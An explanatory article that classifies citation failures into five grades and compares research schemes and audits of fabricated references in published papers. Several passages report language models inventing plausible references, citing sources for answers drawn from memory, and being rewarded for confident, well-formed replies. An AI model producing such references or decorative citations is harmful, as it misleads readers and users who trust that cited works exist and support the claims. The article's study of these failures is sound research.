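# Citation Failures in Human and AI Writing, from Invented Sources to Subtle Misrepresentation

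## What a citation promises and five ways it can fail

A citation links a statement to another work, usually so that readers can see what the statement is based on. It has two parts: a marker in the sentence, such as a number or a name and year, and a fuller reference with the authors, title, date and often an identifier or web address. Writers cite for many reasons. *Rethinking Inline Citation Verification in Scholarly Communication* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists crediting earlier researchers, supporting an argument with evidence, defending a method and placing work in a wider debate.

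A writer who cites a work as evidence for a claim (the statement that carries the citation) promises that the work exists, that it is the work the reference names, that it addresses the claim, and that it fully supports the claim. The writer makes the first two promises through the reference. *An analysis of citing and referencing habits across all scholarly disciplines* (2022) quotes a similar definition, in which a reference identifies whose words the reader is seeing and where to find the original. Readers mostly take all four promises on trust. Xu, Qiu and colleagues observe in *GHOSTCITE* (2026) that readers assume a cited work exists and supports the claim, and rarely check.

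"Supports" needs a definition because researchers use the word differently. The annotators for *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025) used a lenient definition, under which sentences support a claim if, assuming they are true, they give a reader more reason to believe it. By that definition, a trial in elderly patients supports a claim about patients of all ages, because it makes the claim slightly more likely. *InsightRAG* (2026), on machine-written surveys of scientific literature, reserves full support for a source that backs every material assertion in the claim. The stricter definition is closer to what readers rely on. A source supports a claim when a careful reader of the source would accept the claim based on it.

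Each kind of failure breaks one of the four promises. There are five kinds because full support can fail in two ways: the source may conflict with the claim or support only part of it.

### One claim, spoiled five ways

As an invented example, suppose Okafor and Lindqvist publish a trial in 2019 of 4,000 people over 65 with type 2 diabetes, half of whom take a drug named veltorin and half a placebo. Over two years, 152 people on veltorin go into hospital with heart failure, 24 per cent fewer than the 200 on placebo. A writer can accurately cite the trial for the claim that veltorin cut hospital admissions for heart failure by 24 per cent in people over 65 with type 2 diabetes. The examples below show the same citation with each fault in turn.

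| Grade | What the writer states | What the writer cites |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Nonexistent source | The sound claim | Okafor and Lindqvist (2021), "Veltorin in later life", which nobody ever published |
| 2. Misattributed source | The sound claim | The 2019 trial, but under the name "Lindgren" and with the identifier of an article on knee surgery |
| 3. Irrelevant source | The sound claim | A real, correctly named article on how to store veltorin |
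| 4. Misreported source | Veltorin cut admissions by 42 per cent in people over 65 with type 2 diabetes | The 2019 trial, correctly named |
| 5. Partial support | Veltorin cuts admissions by 24 per cent in people with type 2 diabetes | The 2019 trial, correctly named |

A person or a checker (a program, often built on AI, that judges whether a citation is sound) can catch a nonexistent source by reading only the reference and searching for it in a catalogue. The program that Xu and colleagues built splits the reference into fields and looks for the title among its own past results, then in academic databases, then on the open web. It marks the reference invalid unless it finds a title that is at least about 90 per cent similar, which allows for a difference of a word or two in a long title. Web addresses are even simpler to test. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial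 LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes an 83-line program that requests the page and, if it is missing, looks for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of the web. An archived copy shows that the page once existed. If there is no copy, the page probably never existed.

A misattributed source survives that search, at least partly, because the trial is real. The checker has to open the record and compare its authors, title, year and identifier with those in the reference. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) describes a *Nature* feature by Stokel-Walker and Van Noorden that a reference list attributed to "Jo, A.". The name matches the credit of the feature's illustrator, Pawel Jońca, so an automatic record harvester probably picked up the wrong person. Comparing these details won't reveal every misattribution. If the writer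 credits the 24 per cent to a 2017 paper in which Okafor and Lindqvist only set out their plans for the trial, every detail of the reference will be correct even though the result comes from a different source.

The line between a wrong reference and a nonexistent one is partly a matter of convention. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) separates a fabricated value, which has no source, from a substituted value, which belongs to some other real record. A fabricated value suggests invention, while a substituted one suggests that a lookup fetched the wrong entry. Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) don't make this distinction in *CiteAudit*. They label a reference "fake" if the work does not exist or if any one field fails to match, with some tolerance for preprints and variant names. A count of fakes under that rule mixes grades 1 and 2.

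The catalogue and the record show no problem with the article on storing veltorin, so someone has to read the abstract. Usually that is enough. In *How Are Citations Wrong?*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) show an article on the mating of moths cited for a sentence on organic materials in electronic devices, because a fault in the system that resolves identifiers had attached it to thousands of unrelated studies. A citation to a more closely related article takes longer to check. If the writer had cited a different veltorin trial, one about blood sugar, its abstract would not mention heart failure, but a table near the end might, so the checker would have to read the whole article. For that reason, the instructions in *InsightRAG* require the judge to read the complete paper before deciding.

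The claim with the misreported 42 per cent looks right to a checker who reads only the abstract, because the drug, patients and outcome all match. To catch the error, the checker must find the figure in the source and compare the two numbers. Liu and colleagues reproduce a real case with the same swap of digits, in which researchers on HIV treatment reported 32 per cent loss to follow-up but their source gives an average of 23. The comparison takes seconds, and most of the work is finding the figure, since a trial report may give its result in the text, in a table or as a rate per year.

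With partial support, even the cited passage seems to match the claim. The drug, the outcome and the 24 per cent are all there, but the writer has dropped "over 65". The trial does not show whether younger people with diabetes respond in the same way. To catch the omission, the checker has to compare each part of the claim, including whom it covers, with the passage. Support is also partial when the writer adds something, such as a statement that veltorin prolongs life, that the trial does not back. *The Extractive-Abstractive Spectrum* (2024) has annotators answer two questions for each sentence, whether its sources together support all the information in it and which of them support some. Its example of incomplete support is a sentence that places an Iranian village in a region that does not appear in the source.

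The grades are therefore ordered by how much a checker must read: a reference, a record, an abstract, a passage, and then the passage together with every limit in the claim. Software that automates the work tends to follow the same order. *RefVerifier* (2026) looks up the record, fetches the full text, confirms that it has the right paper, and then checks the claim. A first run of *sciwrite-lint* (2026) on a manuscript takes up to half an hour, most of it spent comparing claims with sources.

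Confirming that a work exists is quick, but proving that one does not exist can take a long time because no catalogue is complete. Xu and colleagues needed 16 people for about a month to resolve 2,530 references that their program had flagged.

### Effort and harm

The failures may rank differently by harm. In the first three rows of the table the claim is true, so believing it does a reader little harm beyond a futile search. In the last two, the reader is left with a wrong or unproven belief about a drug. The example makes the low grades look somewhat less harmful than they are, since a writer who invents a source may well invent the finding too, but real cases show a similar split.

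*The mystery of the phantom reference* (Harzing and Kroonenberg, 2017) investigates a nonexistent article on scientific writing by "Van der Geer" that was cited in 398 records in a major citation index. The publisher Elsevier had invented it as a formatting example, conference organisers had copied it into their templates, and authors had forgotten to delete it. Some papers attached it to statements about semiconductors or blood pressure, though it is hard to identify anyone who was misled.

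In 1980, Jane Porter and Hershel Jick published a five-sentence letter in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Among 39,946 hospital patients, of whom 11,882 had received a narcotic, they found four well-documented cases of addiction in people with no history of it. They concluded that addiction was rare in such patients in hospital. Becker and Fiellin (2017) recount in *Limited evidence, faulty reasoning, and potential for a global opioid crisis* that other authors had cited the letter 608 times by 2017, mostly as evidence that addiction is rare in patients on opioids. Fewer than a fifth of the citations acknowledged the restriction to hospitals, according to the analysis that Fang and colleagues cite. The rest omitted it, just as the veltorin claim omitted "over 65", and the error was repeated for decades while doctors prescribed opioids for use at home.

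Researchers disagree about how much the letter contributed to the American opioid crisis. David Juurlink, who led the 2017 analysis, told CBS News that its role was difficult to overstate, whereas Becker and Fiellin doubt that the letter on its own had a profound effect on care. Even if they are right, it did more damage than Van der Geer. Yet *Understanding before verifying* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) ranks citation errors by severity and classes a claim that overreaches its source as a minor error, a description that would fit much of the letter's misuse. The ranking is based on the gap between claim and source, which is a poor guide to the harm that follows. Invented sources can do harm too. Rao and colleagues recall the New York lawyer whom a court sanctioned in 2023 for a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up.

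### How a language model produces a reference

A language model is a program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to predict the next word or piece of a word from those before it. When it writes without looking anything up, it adds whatever is likely to come next, and a reference is an easy pattern to continue: surnames, a year, a title on the topic, and a journal in the field.

Niimi (2025), in *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*, asked GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, for papers on a marketing technique and received a perfectly formatted reference to an article that does not exist. The journal is real, but two of the surnames seem to come from one genuine study and the opening of the title from another. Niimi then collected 100 computer science references from the model and compared them with the true records. The model got titles and first authors right most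 often, journals and page numbers only for much-cited works, and years hardly ever. Accuracy began to rise at around 90 citations per work, and beyond roughly 1,200 the model reproduced records almost word for word. Niimi uses citation count as a proxy for how often a record appeared in the training text. If that is right, grades 1 and 2 belong to the same continuum, in which the model recites a famous paper correctly, garbles a moderately known one, and makes up something plausible when it remembers almost nothing. One hundred references from one model is a small sample for setting exact thresholds, but the general pattern fits how such models learn.

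A search-augmented model retrieves web pages or documents and uses them to write its answer, so it can copy a reference that a model without search would have to recall. But *Unmediated AI-Assisted Scholarly Citations* (2026) warns that a model may corrupt the bibliographic data while processing the search results. Rao and colleagues suspect that systems that run many searches for a long report sometimes blend the addresses of several pages into a new one, but they could not inspect the commercial systems to confirm this.

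A search-augmented model may also answer from memory instead of using the passages it retrieved. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) changed a fact, such as a date, throughout the retrieved passages and asked the question again. A model that relied on the passages would give the altered fact. Some answers kept the original, which could only have come from memory, and in all but the two smallest models at least 89 per cent of those answers still carried a citation. When the passages are unedited, such a citation can be sound, because the source supports the claim even though the model took the claim from memory. The five grades do not count this as a failure, because they are based only on comparing the claim with the source.

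### Scores for checkers, annotators and models

Suppose that 20 citations in a set of 100 are faulty. A checker flags 25, and 15 of those really are faulty. The other 10 are false positives, sound citations that the checker flagged. Its precision, the share of flags that are right, is 15/25 = 0.60, and its recall, the share of faults that it found, is 15/20 = 0.75. F1 combines the two on a scale from 0 to 1:

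F1 = 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75) = 0.67

A checker that flagged all 100 would have perfect recall, but a precision of 0.20 and an F1 of only 0.33. False positives also take up people's time. Sixteen people spent a month on 2,530 flagged references, of which 739 were invalid.

When a checker classifies citation faults, researchers often report macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for each category. This gives rare categories the same weight as common ones. In the test set of Liu and colleagues, the 25 citations with partial evidence count for as much as the 431 with no evidence.

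All such scores depend on human labels, and people disagree. Kappa measures how far two annotators agree beyond chance, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. One annotator in the study by Abbas and colleagues matched the automatic labels on 81.7 per cent of items, for a kappa of 0.637. Kappa is much lower than the raw match rate because, with two roughly equal classes, guessing would match about half the labels. By a common convention, values from 0.61 to 0.80 count as "substantial" agreement.

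In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a grader gives each one a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Niimi notes that training on human feedback can penalise "I don't know" and favour confident, well-formed replies. An invented reference in perfect format is both. What the model learns about citations depends on which failures the grader checks for. If the grader only tests whether a cited page opens, the article on storing veltorin earns full marks.

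## How researchers have classified citation errors

Medical researchers have audited citations since at least 1985, when De Lacey, Record and Wade reported high error rates in major medical journals. Medical auditors separate citation errors from quotation errors. A citation error is a mistake in the reference itself, such as a misspelled name or a wrong page number, and belongs to grade 2. A quotation error is a mismatch between a claim and the real source cited for it, whether or not the writer uses quotation marks, and may belong to grade 3, 4 or 5.

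The auditors then divide quotation errors into major and minor. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, pooled 46 audits and note that neither term has a universal definition. Usually, a major error seriously misrepresents the source, and a minor error is an inconsistency or factual slip that does not invalidate the claim. De Lacey's team checked a statement that "immediate memory span is intact" in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, and classed it as a major error because the cited source did not mention the syndrome. They classed a mention of "42 patients" as a minor error; the cited report described 42 abscesses in 40 patients.

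These two labels describe the size of an error and don't correspond to the grades. The Korsakoff source is irrelevant (grade 3), and the abscess report is misreported (grade 4). Citing a trial for the opposite of its result would also be a grade 4 failure, but a major one. Because size is a matter of degree, auditors can draw the line between major and minor errors in different places. *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles* applied one set of definitions to 15 audits and classed 64.8 per cent of content errors as major. Baethge and Jergas kept each audit's own definitions and found nearly equal rates of major and minor errors. The two reviews cover different sets of audits, so the definitions may explain only part of the gap.

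### Labels for whether a source supports a sentence

Researchers who study language models began classifying citation errors later, and some started with a yes-or-no judgment. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) defined a standard called Attributable to Identified Sources (AIS) in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*. The annotator puts "According to" and the source in front of the sentence and asks whether an ordinary hearer would affirm the result. For example, one passage gives George Harrison's date of birth and the release date of his album *Wonderwall Music*. "According to this passage, Harrison was 25 when the album came out" passes the test, although the hearer has to calculate his age from the two dates.

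Annotators first read the sentence without the source and decide whether they can understand it. They then see the source and judge whether it supports all the information in the sentence. They answer "no" if context is missing, the wording is misleading or a detail is slightly altered. The veltorin claim therefore gets the same "no" whether it gives 42 per cent instead of 24, omits "over 65" or cites the article on storage. Rashkin and colleagues chose a yes-or-no question to keep the task simple, and they acknowledge that some uses call for finer measures.

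Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, kept the AIS test but let annotators rate each citation as full, partial or no support. Support is partial when the source backs some of the sentence and omits or contradicts the rest. "No support" means that the source backs no part of the sentence, either because it is irrelevant or because it contradicts the sentence, so the label covers both an article on storing veltorin and a trial with the opposite result. The claim with the wrong 42 per cent would probably count as partial support, since the drug, the patients and the direction of the effect are correct.

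They also judge a sentence's citations together, so a source that supports only part of the sentence counts as a failure only if no other cited source supports the rest. In their example, a sentence lists better cardiovascular health and lower cholesterol as benefits of cycling and cites one page for each. Both citations count as accurate because the two pages together support the whole sentence, though neither does alone.

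Yue, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Evaluation of Attribution by Large Language Models*, argue that knowing the type of error is more useful than knowing the degree of support. They label an answer attributable if the source fully supports it, contradictory if the source conflicts with it, and extrapolatory if the source has too little information to validate it. One contradictory answer came from the search engine New Bing, which gave German unemployment in 2020 as 4.31 per cent but cited a page with the figure 3.81. New Bing also gave $6.34 in California as the highest US petrol price and cited a news report on the national average. That answer is extrapolatory because the report is on the right subject but lacks the figure. The same label also covers sources on an unrelated subject, as in one of their constructed examples, where a sentence about St Paul's "thorn in his side"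 cites an encyclopedia article on thorn, a letter of the Old English alphabet.

So the "extrapolatory" label covers both irrelevant sources and those that partly support the claim, while "no support" covers both irrelevant and contradictory sources. *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?* (2024) separates these cases with four labels: supportive, insufficient, contradictory and irrelevant. Insufficient, contradictory and irrelevant correspond closely to grades 5, 4 and 3, respectively.

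### Finer schemes

Sarol, Ming and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing citation integrity in biomedical publications*, divided the medical tradition's major and minor errors into seven categories and applied them to 3,063 citations of 100 much-cited articles. An error is major if the source contradicts the claim, is relevant but does not support all of the claim, or is irrelevant. It is minor if the writer oversimplifies a finding, misquotes a number, or cites an article for something that the article takes from another source. The last minor category, "etiquette", covers ambiguous citations where readers can't tell what the writer is citing the source for, often because one marker covers several works.

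Etiquette errors account for 417 of the 1,200 errors they found. Excluding these and the 82 indirect citations lowers the share of faulty citations from 39 per cent to 23 per cent. Most other schemes have neither category, so published error rates differ partly because the schemes use different categories.

He and colleagues adapted this scheme in August 2026 for 1,444 citations from library and information science. They use six labels, in this order:

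1. *Unrelated*: the source is on a different topic.
2. *Peripheral*: the source is on a related topic but does not discuss the claim.
3. *Misreported*: the source discusses the claim, but the writer gets a value or an interpretation wrong.
4. *Contradicted*: the source explicitly gives the opposite conclusion.
5. *Partially supported*: the source clearly supports at least one part of the claim, but the writer generalises, extrapolates or overstates.
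6. *Accurate*: the claim matches the source in scope and strength.

The first four are major errors and the fifth is minor. If several labels fit, the annotator must choose the one nearest the top, which is the most serious.

VeriCite, the dataset that Liu and colleagues released in November 2026, has nine error categories. Four of them, in the scheme's own terms, do not require semantic understanding:

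- *Numeric Error*: a wrong value.
- *Opposite*: a reversed finding.
- *Entity Error*: a wrong name or other detail, such as one eye disease for another.
- *Tortured Phrase*: an odd substitute for a standard term, such as "device learning" for "machine learning".

Four others do require it:

- *Over-Generalization*: a specific finding stretched into a broad one.
- *Over-Specific*: a general finding presented as a narrow one.
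- *Partial Evidence*: a claim with an extra part that the source does not cover.
- *No Evidence*: a claim for which the source has no supporting statement.

The ninth category is *Other*. Dropping "over 65" from the veltorin claim would be an Over-Generalization, and adding that the drug prolongs life would be Partial Evidence. The errors in the dataset are deliberate distortions of accurate citations, but Liu and colleagues also found a real published example of every category except Other.

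CiteAudit, by Shi and colleagues, classifies only faults in the reference itself. A title error may be a swapped keyword, a paraphrase or an invented title. An author error may be an added, missing or altered name, or an invented author list. Metadata errors are wrong venues, years and identifiers. Compound errors combine faults in two or more fields, and Shi and colleagues consider these the most severe. The classification excludes capitalisation and missing page numbers.

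The table gives the label that each scheme would assign to each grade. A dash means that the scheme does not cover it.

| Scheme | 1. Nonexistent | 2. Misattributed | 3. Irrelevant | 4. Misreported | 5. Partial support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical audits, as in Baethge and Jergas | – | Citation error, counted separately | Major | Major or minor | Major or minor |
| Rashkin and colleagues, AIS | – | – | Not attributable | Not attributable | Not attributable |
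| Liu, Zhang and Liang | – | – | No support | No support, or partial if the rest holds | Partial support |
| Yue and colleagues | – | – | Extrapolatory | Contradictory | Extrapolatory |
| *Can LLMs Evaluate Complex Attribution in QA?* | – | – | Irrelevant | Contradictory | Insufficient |
| Sarol and colleagues | – | – | Irrelevant, or not substantiated | Contradicted or misquoted | Oversimplified, or not substantiated |
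| He and colleagues | – | – | Unrelated or peripheral | Misreported or contradicted | Partially supported |
| Liu and colleagues, VeriCite | – | – | No Evidence | Numeric Error, Opposite, Entity Error, Over-Specific | Over-Generalization, Partial Evidence |
| Shi and colleagues, CiteAudit | Title, author, metadata or compound error | The same labels | – | – | – |

Tortured Phrase does not fit naturally in the table because it is a fault of wording, and readers may still be able to work out the meaning. Etiquette does not fit either, because readers cannot compare a claim with its source unless they know what the claim is.

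### Where the schemes disagree

Two of the schemes rank errors by seriousness, but in different orders. Sarol and colleagues put contradiction first, while He and colleagues put it fourth, below a source on the wrong topic. Sarol and colleagues treat a misquoted number as a minor error, and He and colleagues treat it as a major one. Suppose a writer states that veltorin cut admissions by 42 per cent in people with type 2 diabetes, getting the number wrong and omitting the age limit. Both teams tell annotators to choose the more serious label, so this claim would be "misreported", a major error, under He and colleagues' scheme and "oversimplified", a minor error, under Sarol and colleagues'.

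Neither team measured harm to readers. He and colleagues' ranking by seriousness also runs roughly from the failures that take the least reading to find to those that take the most. The misuse of the Porter and Jick letter is evidence against treating that ranking as a ranking of harm, since the failures easiest to catch would then be the most harmful.

VeriCite's division of errors by semantic understanding differs from the order of the grades, although it resembles a measure of effort. It places No Evidence, which covers grade 3, among the harder categories, even though the language models that Liu and colleagues tested did best on it. It places Numeric Error, a form of grade 4, among the easier ones because VeriCite supplies the relevant passage with the claim, so nobody has to search an article for the figure.

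Some of VeriCite's real examples fit a different category better. One paper reports three focus groups, "a number recommended in recently published studies", and cites a survey of 220 papers in which the number of groups ranged from 1 to 96. The survey recommended no number. VeriCite labels this Over-Specific, but the paper misreports a description as a recommendation. When the survey's authors later checked 205 articles that cited it, they found this mistake in 50.7 per cent. Another paper cites a study of concrete made with fly ash for the statement that new technology has a significant impact on human health. VeriCite calls this an Over-Generalization. He and colleagues' definitions would class the citation as unrelated, which moves it from grade 5 to grade 3.

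The Over-Specific category has another problem. If a study records age, income and destination, a writer who mentions only age has left something out, but a careful reader of the study would still accept the statement. The citation fails only if the writer implies that the study recorded nothing else.

Classification schemes differ most in whether they assess references or claims. CiteAudit assesses references, so a reference list can be perfect by its standard even if every sentence in the paper misreports its source. VeriCite's annotators saw only a sentence and a passage, so they could not have noticed a wrong author or a dead identifier. A low error rate on one type of scheme is therefore no evidence of a low rate on the other.

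### How far annotators agree

Agreement between annotators gives some idea of how clear the boundaries between categories are. The figures below are kappa, or a similar statistic for more than two annotators.

| Scheme | What the annotators judged | Agreement beyond chance |
|---|---|---|
| Medical audits, as in Baethge and Jergas | Quotation errors | Mean of 0.73 in seven audits, from 0.61 to 0.96 |
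| Rashkin and colleagues | Attributable or not | 0.69 to 0.79 on four datasets |
| Sarol and colleagues | Accurate or one of seven errors | 0.18, then 0.31 |
| He and colleagues | Six labels | 0.748 |
| He and colleagues | Accurate, minor or major | 0.752 |
| Liu and colleagues, VeriCite | Error categories, 15 citations | 0.763 |
| Liu and colleagues, VeriCite | Error categories, 49 citations | 0.634 |

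Liu, Zhang and Liang report only raw agreement, which was above 82 per cent on all their judgements and is not comparable with kappa.

The VeriCite samples are small. With 15 citations, changing one label moves the raw agreement by almost seven percentage points, so the gap between 0.763 and 0.634 may mean little. The task was also easier than an audit of real papers. In the larger sample, one annotator had distorted each sentence to fit a category, and the other had to identify that category from the sentence and the passage. Natural errors rarely fall so neatly into separate categories. A machine-learning expert then checked the labels both annotators had agreed on, and confirmed 83.3 per cent of them in the smaller sample and all of them in the larger.

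Sarol and colleagues report much lower agreement, probably in part because evidence is hard to find in a long article. Their annotators' agreement on which source sentences were relevant was only 0.20, and later 0.37. But He and colleagues' annotators also chose evidence from full articles, so the search can't be the whole explanation. He and colleagues employed three experts in the papers' field and revised their guidelines over several pilot rounds. Sarol and colleagues employed five life-science students and measured agreement during the first two phases, while the students were still learning the scheme. Later rounds of review improved the final labels, but there is no agreement figure for them.

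In the study by He and colleagues, merging the four major labels into one raised agreement only from 0.748 to 0.752. If annotators had often confused one major label with another, such as peripheral sources with misreported ones, agreement should have risen much more. Most of their disagreements were therefore probably about whether a citation was accurate, slightly wrong or seriously wrong. This is consistent with Baethge and Jergas's remark that auditors may agree better on major errors than on minor ones. Sarol and colleagues likewise found that distinguishing a claim its source fails to substantiate from one that is merely oversimplified is partly subjective.

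Two VeriCite cases illustrate such disagreements. In the first, a sentence mentions a dataset with "user questions", while the source describes training data for a program that classifies users' intents. The annotators accepted the sentence because intents imply questions, but five of the eight models that Liu and colleagues tested labeled it an error. In the second, a sentence states that a dataset has 300 more annotations than its predecessor, but the true difference is 278. The annotators marked this as a Numeric Error, though many readers would accept 300 as a round number.

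Training and time can make annotators stricter. Two authors from Rashkin and colleagues' team re-judged 100 items and were more critical than the regular annotators, particularly where the wording was vague. The regular annotators accepted an answer about John Adams although the source passage used only the surname. The two authors rejected it because the passage might have been about a different Adams. Whether a citation belongs in grade 5 therefore depends partly on how much a reader is willing to infer.

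### Four hard cases

A true claim can have a useless source. If a writer correctly reports veltorin's effect but cites the article on storage, He and colleagues would label the citation "peripheral", a major error, even though readers who believe the sentence are not misinformed. Most support schemes deliberately separate support from truth. Rashkin and colleagues avoid judging whether a sentence is true, and Liu, Zhang and Liang stress that verifiability differs from factuality. The reverse case is more troubling. A writer who accurately reports a false finding from a poor or retracted study passes every test in this section. The five grades don't cover that failure either, because they don't assess the source itself. Rashkin and colleagues leave the quality of the source to a separate measure.

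The schemes treat secondary citations differently. A writer might cite a review article for the 24 per cent figure, which the review took from Okafor and Lindqvist's trial. Many medical auditors count this as an error. Baethge and Jergas give three reasons: the reader does not find the claim in its original form, the reviewers get credit that belongs to the researchers, and secondary quotations are themselves often wrong. Sarol and colleagues also label it a minor error, but when they trained a checker they merged it with accurate citations, because the content is usually right. It passes the AIS test. On the five-grade scale, the grade depends on what the sentence credits to the review. "Veltorin cut admissions by 24 per cent" is sound if a careful reader of the review would accept it. "The reviewers' trial found a cut of 24 per cent" is grade 2, because it credits the result to the wrong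 work.

A wrong year in a reference to a real paper is also grade 2. It is usually harmless because readers can still find the paper by its title. CiteAudit allows a difference of up to two years between a preprint and its published version, and counts the reference as fake if the difference is larger. This is a reasonable way to screen for machine-written references, since Niimi's model rarely recalled the right year. The medical audits classify wrong years as citation errors, while the support schemes don't assess the year in the reference.

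The last case is a source that supports the claim but did not contribute to the answer, as can happen when a model answers from memory. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes two kinds of attribution. A corroborative attribution compares the content of an answer with any document, whether or not the model trained on it. A contributive attribution is limited to training sources and concerns why the model gave that answer. All the support labels above are corroborative, so a citation of this kind counts as supported under them, as it does under the five grades. This does no harm to a reader who checks the source, but a developer has more reason to worry, because a model that adds sources to answers it has already formed may do the same when its memory is wrong.

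## Audits of published papers: invented references and misquoted ones

Auditors of published papers have concentrated on two kinds of failure. Since chatbots came into wide use, auditors have searched reference lists for nonexistent sources (grade 1). For four decades, medical researchers have compared claims with the real sources cited for them (grades 3 to 5).

### Counting works that nobody wrote

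A reference that an auditor cannot trace may still be real, because no catalogue is complete. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) therefore measured how far the share of untraceable references had risen since language models arrived, without judging whether any single reference was real.

Their 111 million references come from 2.5 million papers in four archives. Three hold mostly preprints, papers that authors post before peer review: arXiv for mathematics, physics and computing, bioRxiv for biology, and SSRN for the social sciences, law and the humanities. The fourth, PubMed Central, holds published biomedical articles. The procedure has five steps:

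1. A program extracts the title from each reference and looks for it in an index built from two large databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. It finds 95.1 per cent of the titles.
2. A language model removes entries that are probably not academic works, which cuts the unmatched share from 4.9 to 2.33 per cent.
3. The program extracts the remaining titles again, more carefully, and repeats the search. That leaves 1.54 per cent.
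4. It looks up the rest in Google Scholar and accepts a title if there is a clear record of the work or if several papers cite the same title.
5. The researchers compare the unmatched share with its level before language models, which was fairly stable until late 2022. Only the excess counts as invented.

If 1 per cent of an archive's references had always been unmatched and the share is now 1.4 per cent, the estimate would be 0.4 per cent. The table gives the actual estimates for August 2025.

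| Archive | Papers | References | Share invented | Number invented that month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 1,465,145 | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 261,928 | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 421,698 | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central | 374,807 (a 10% sample) | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The PubMed Central count must have been scaled up to the whole archive, because 0.27 per cent of one month's references in the sample would be fewer than a thousand. Zhao and colleagues estimate 146,932 invented references in the four archives for 2025, assuming the trends continued to the end of the year.

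The steepest rise in invented references began in mid-2024, about 18 months after the release of ChatGPT. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the delay reflects the later arrival of AI search and research assistants, which compile citations from the web. They also estimated how much of the text in arXiv abstracts came from language models, and found that subfields with more of it tended to have more invented references (a correlation of 0.44). This is consistent with language models causing most of the rise, although the method can't show where any particular reference came from.

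The estimate depends on the ordinary error rate staying at its 2022 level. If authors now cite more very recent work, which databases have not yet indexed, the unmatched share would rise even if no one invented a reference. Zhao and colleagues report that their sensitivity tests gave consistent results. Other features of the method lower the estimate. It checks only titles, so a reference with a real title and invented authors passes. An invented title also passes the Google Scholar step once several papers have copied it.

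Most of the affected papers contain only a few untraceable references. On arXiv, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references were untraceable grew by 3.6 percentage points, but the share in which at least half were untraceable grew by only 0.1 points. Affected papers tend to be written by newcomers. Before 2023, last authors on affected arXiv papers had published 62 per cent fewer papers than last authors on comparable papers, and on SSRN the gap was 73 per cent. Solo authors and small teams had higher rates of untraceable references than large teams.

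The invented references also misdirect credit. The real scientists they name have, on average, 69 per cent more publications and 58 per cent more citations than the authors named in comparable real references. Most invented references pass moderation and peer review.

### A much lower count from the same archive

Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues audited the open-access part of PubMed Central and published the results in *The Lancet* in May 2026. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* describes how they identified individual invented references. Many references in the archive carry a PubMed identifier, a number that points to a single record in the PubMed index. A program fetched that record and compared it with the reference in the paper. When the two disagreed, it filtered out likely false alarms and searched for the cited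 work in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. The program classed the reference as fabricated if the work was in none of them, and otherwise treated the fault as a wrong identifier.

Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 of nearly 2.5 million papers. The detection program's precision was 91 per cent, so if that figure applies to the final list, about 360 of the 4,046 are real works. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had a fabricated reference. The rate rose to one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 from January to mid-February 2026, according to Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

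As on arXiv, most affected papers have only a few fabricated references, with 2,564 of the 2,810 containing one or two. The worst case that CIDRAP describes is a 2025 article on a technique in urinary surgery, in which 18 of the 30 references checked were fabricated. Each matched the article's narrow topic and named real urologists. Some of these references have already spread to other articles and to systematic reviews that inform clinical care, according to a statement from the University of Eastern Finland, where one of the auditors works.

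These counts are far below the estimate by Zhao and colleagues for the same archive. At the end of 2025, Topaz and colleagues found 51.3 fabricated references per 10,000 papers. They checked about 39 references per paper, so about 0.013 per cent of references were fabricated, roughly a twentieth of the 0.27 per cent that Zhao and colleagues estimated for August.

Most of the gap probably arises because the audit covered only references with PubMed identifiers. HealthDay's *Audit study reveals fabricated references used in number of medical papers* (2026) reports that 97.1 million of the 125.6 million references had one, and that Topaz and colleagues excluded the other 23 per cent. An invented work has no identifier of its own, so a reference to it could enter the audit only if an author or a program had attached another work's number. The audit therefore probably left out many invented references.

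Topaz and colleagues also measured precision but not recall, as Practical Neurology notes, so nobody knows how many fabrications the program missed among the references it checked. Their count is best read as a minimum, and it is better evidence of how fabrication changed over time than of how common it was. They could not establish the cause, but the possibilities they name are language models, paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent or low-quality manuscripts), and changes in which journals the archive indexes.

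### Conference papers checked by hand

Computer scientists have run smaller audits of their own conferences, in which people confirmed each invented reference. Xu and colleagues covered 56,381 papers from eight AI and computer security conferences between 2020 and 2025. Of the 2,530 references their program flagged, 1,301 were real works it had failed to find and 490 were websites or other non-academic sources. The remaining 739 were invalid. Of those, 136 were garbled references to real works, and 603 were untraceable.

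The share of papers with an invalid reference stayed between 0.76 and 0.98 per cent each year from 2020 to 2024, then rose to 1.61 per cent in 2025. Invalid references were therefore already a problem before chatbots. One 2022 paper cites "Heimdallr: Scalable enclaves for modular applications" as a 2021 conference paper, but the conference proceedings contain no such paper. Other errors spread by copying. Sixteen papers cite *AugMix*, a well-known article on image recognition, under the wrong title. Xu and colleagues found the same wrong title in the output of a "cite" button on OpenReview, a website that conferences use for peer review.

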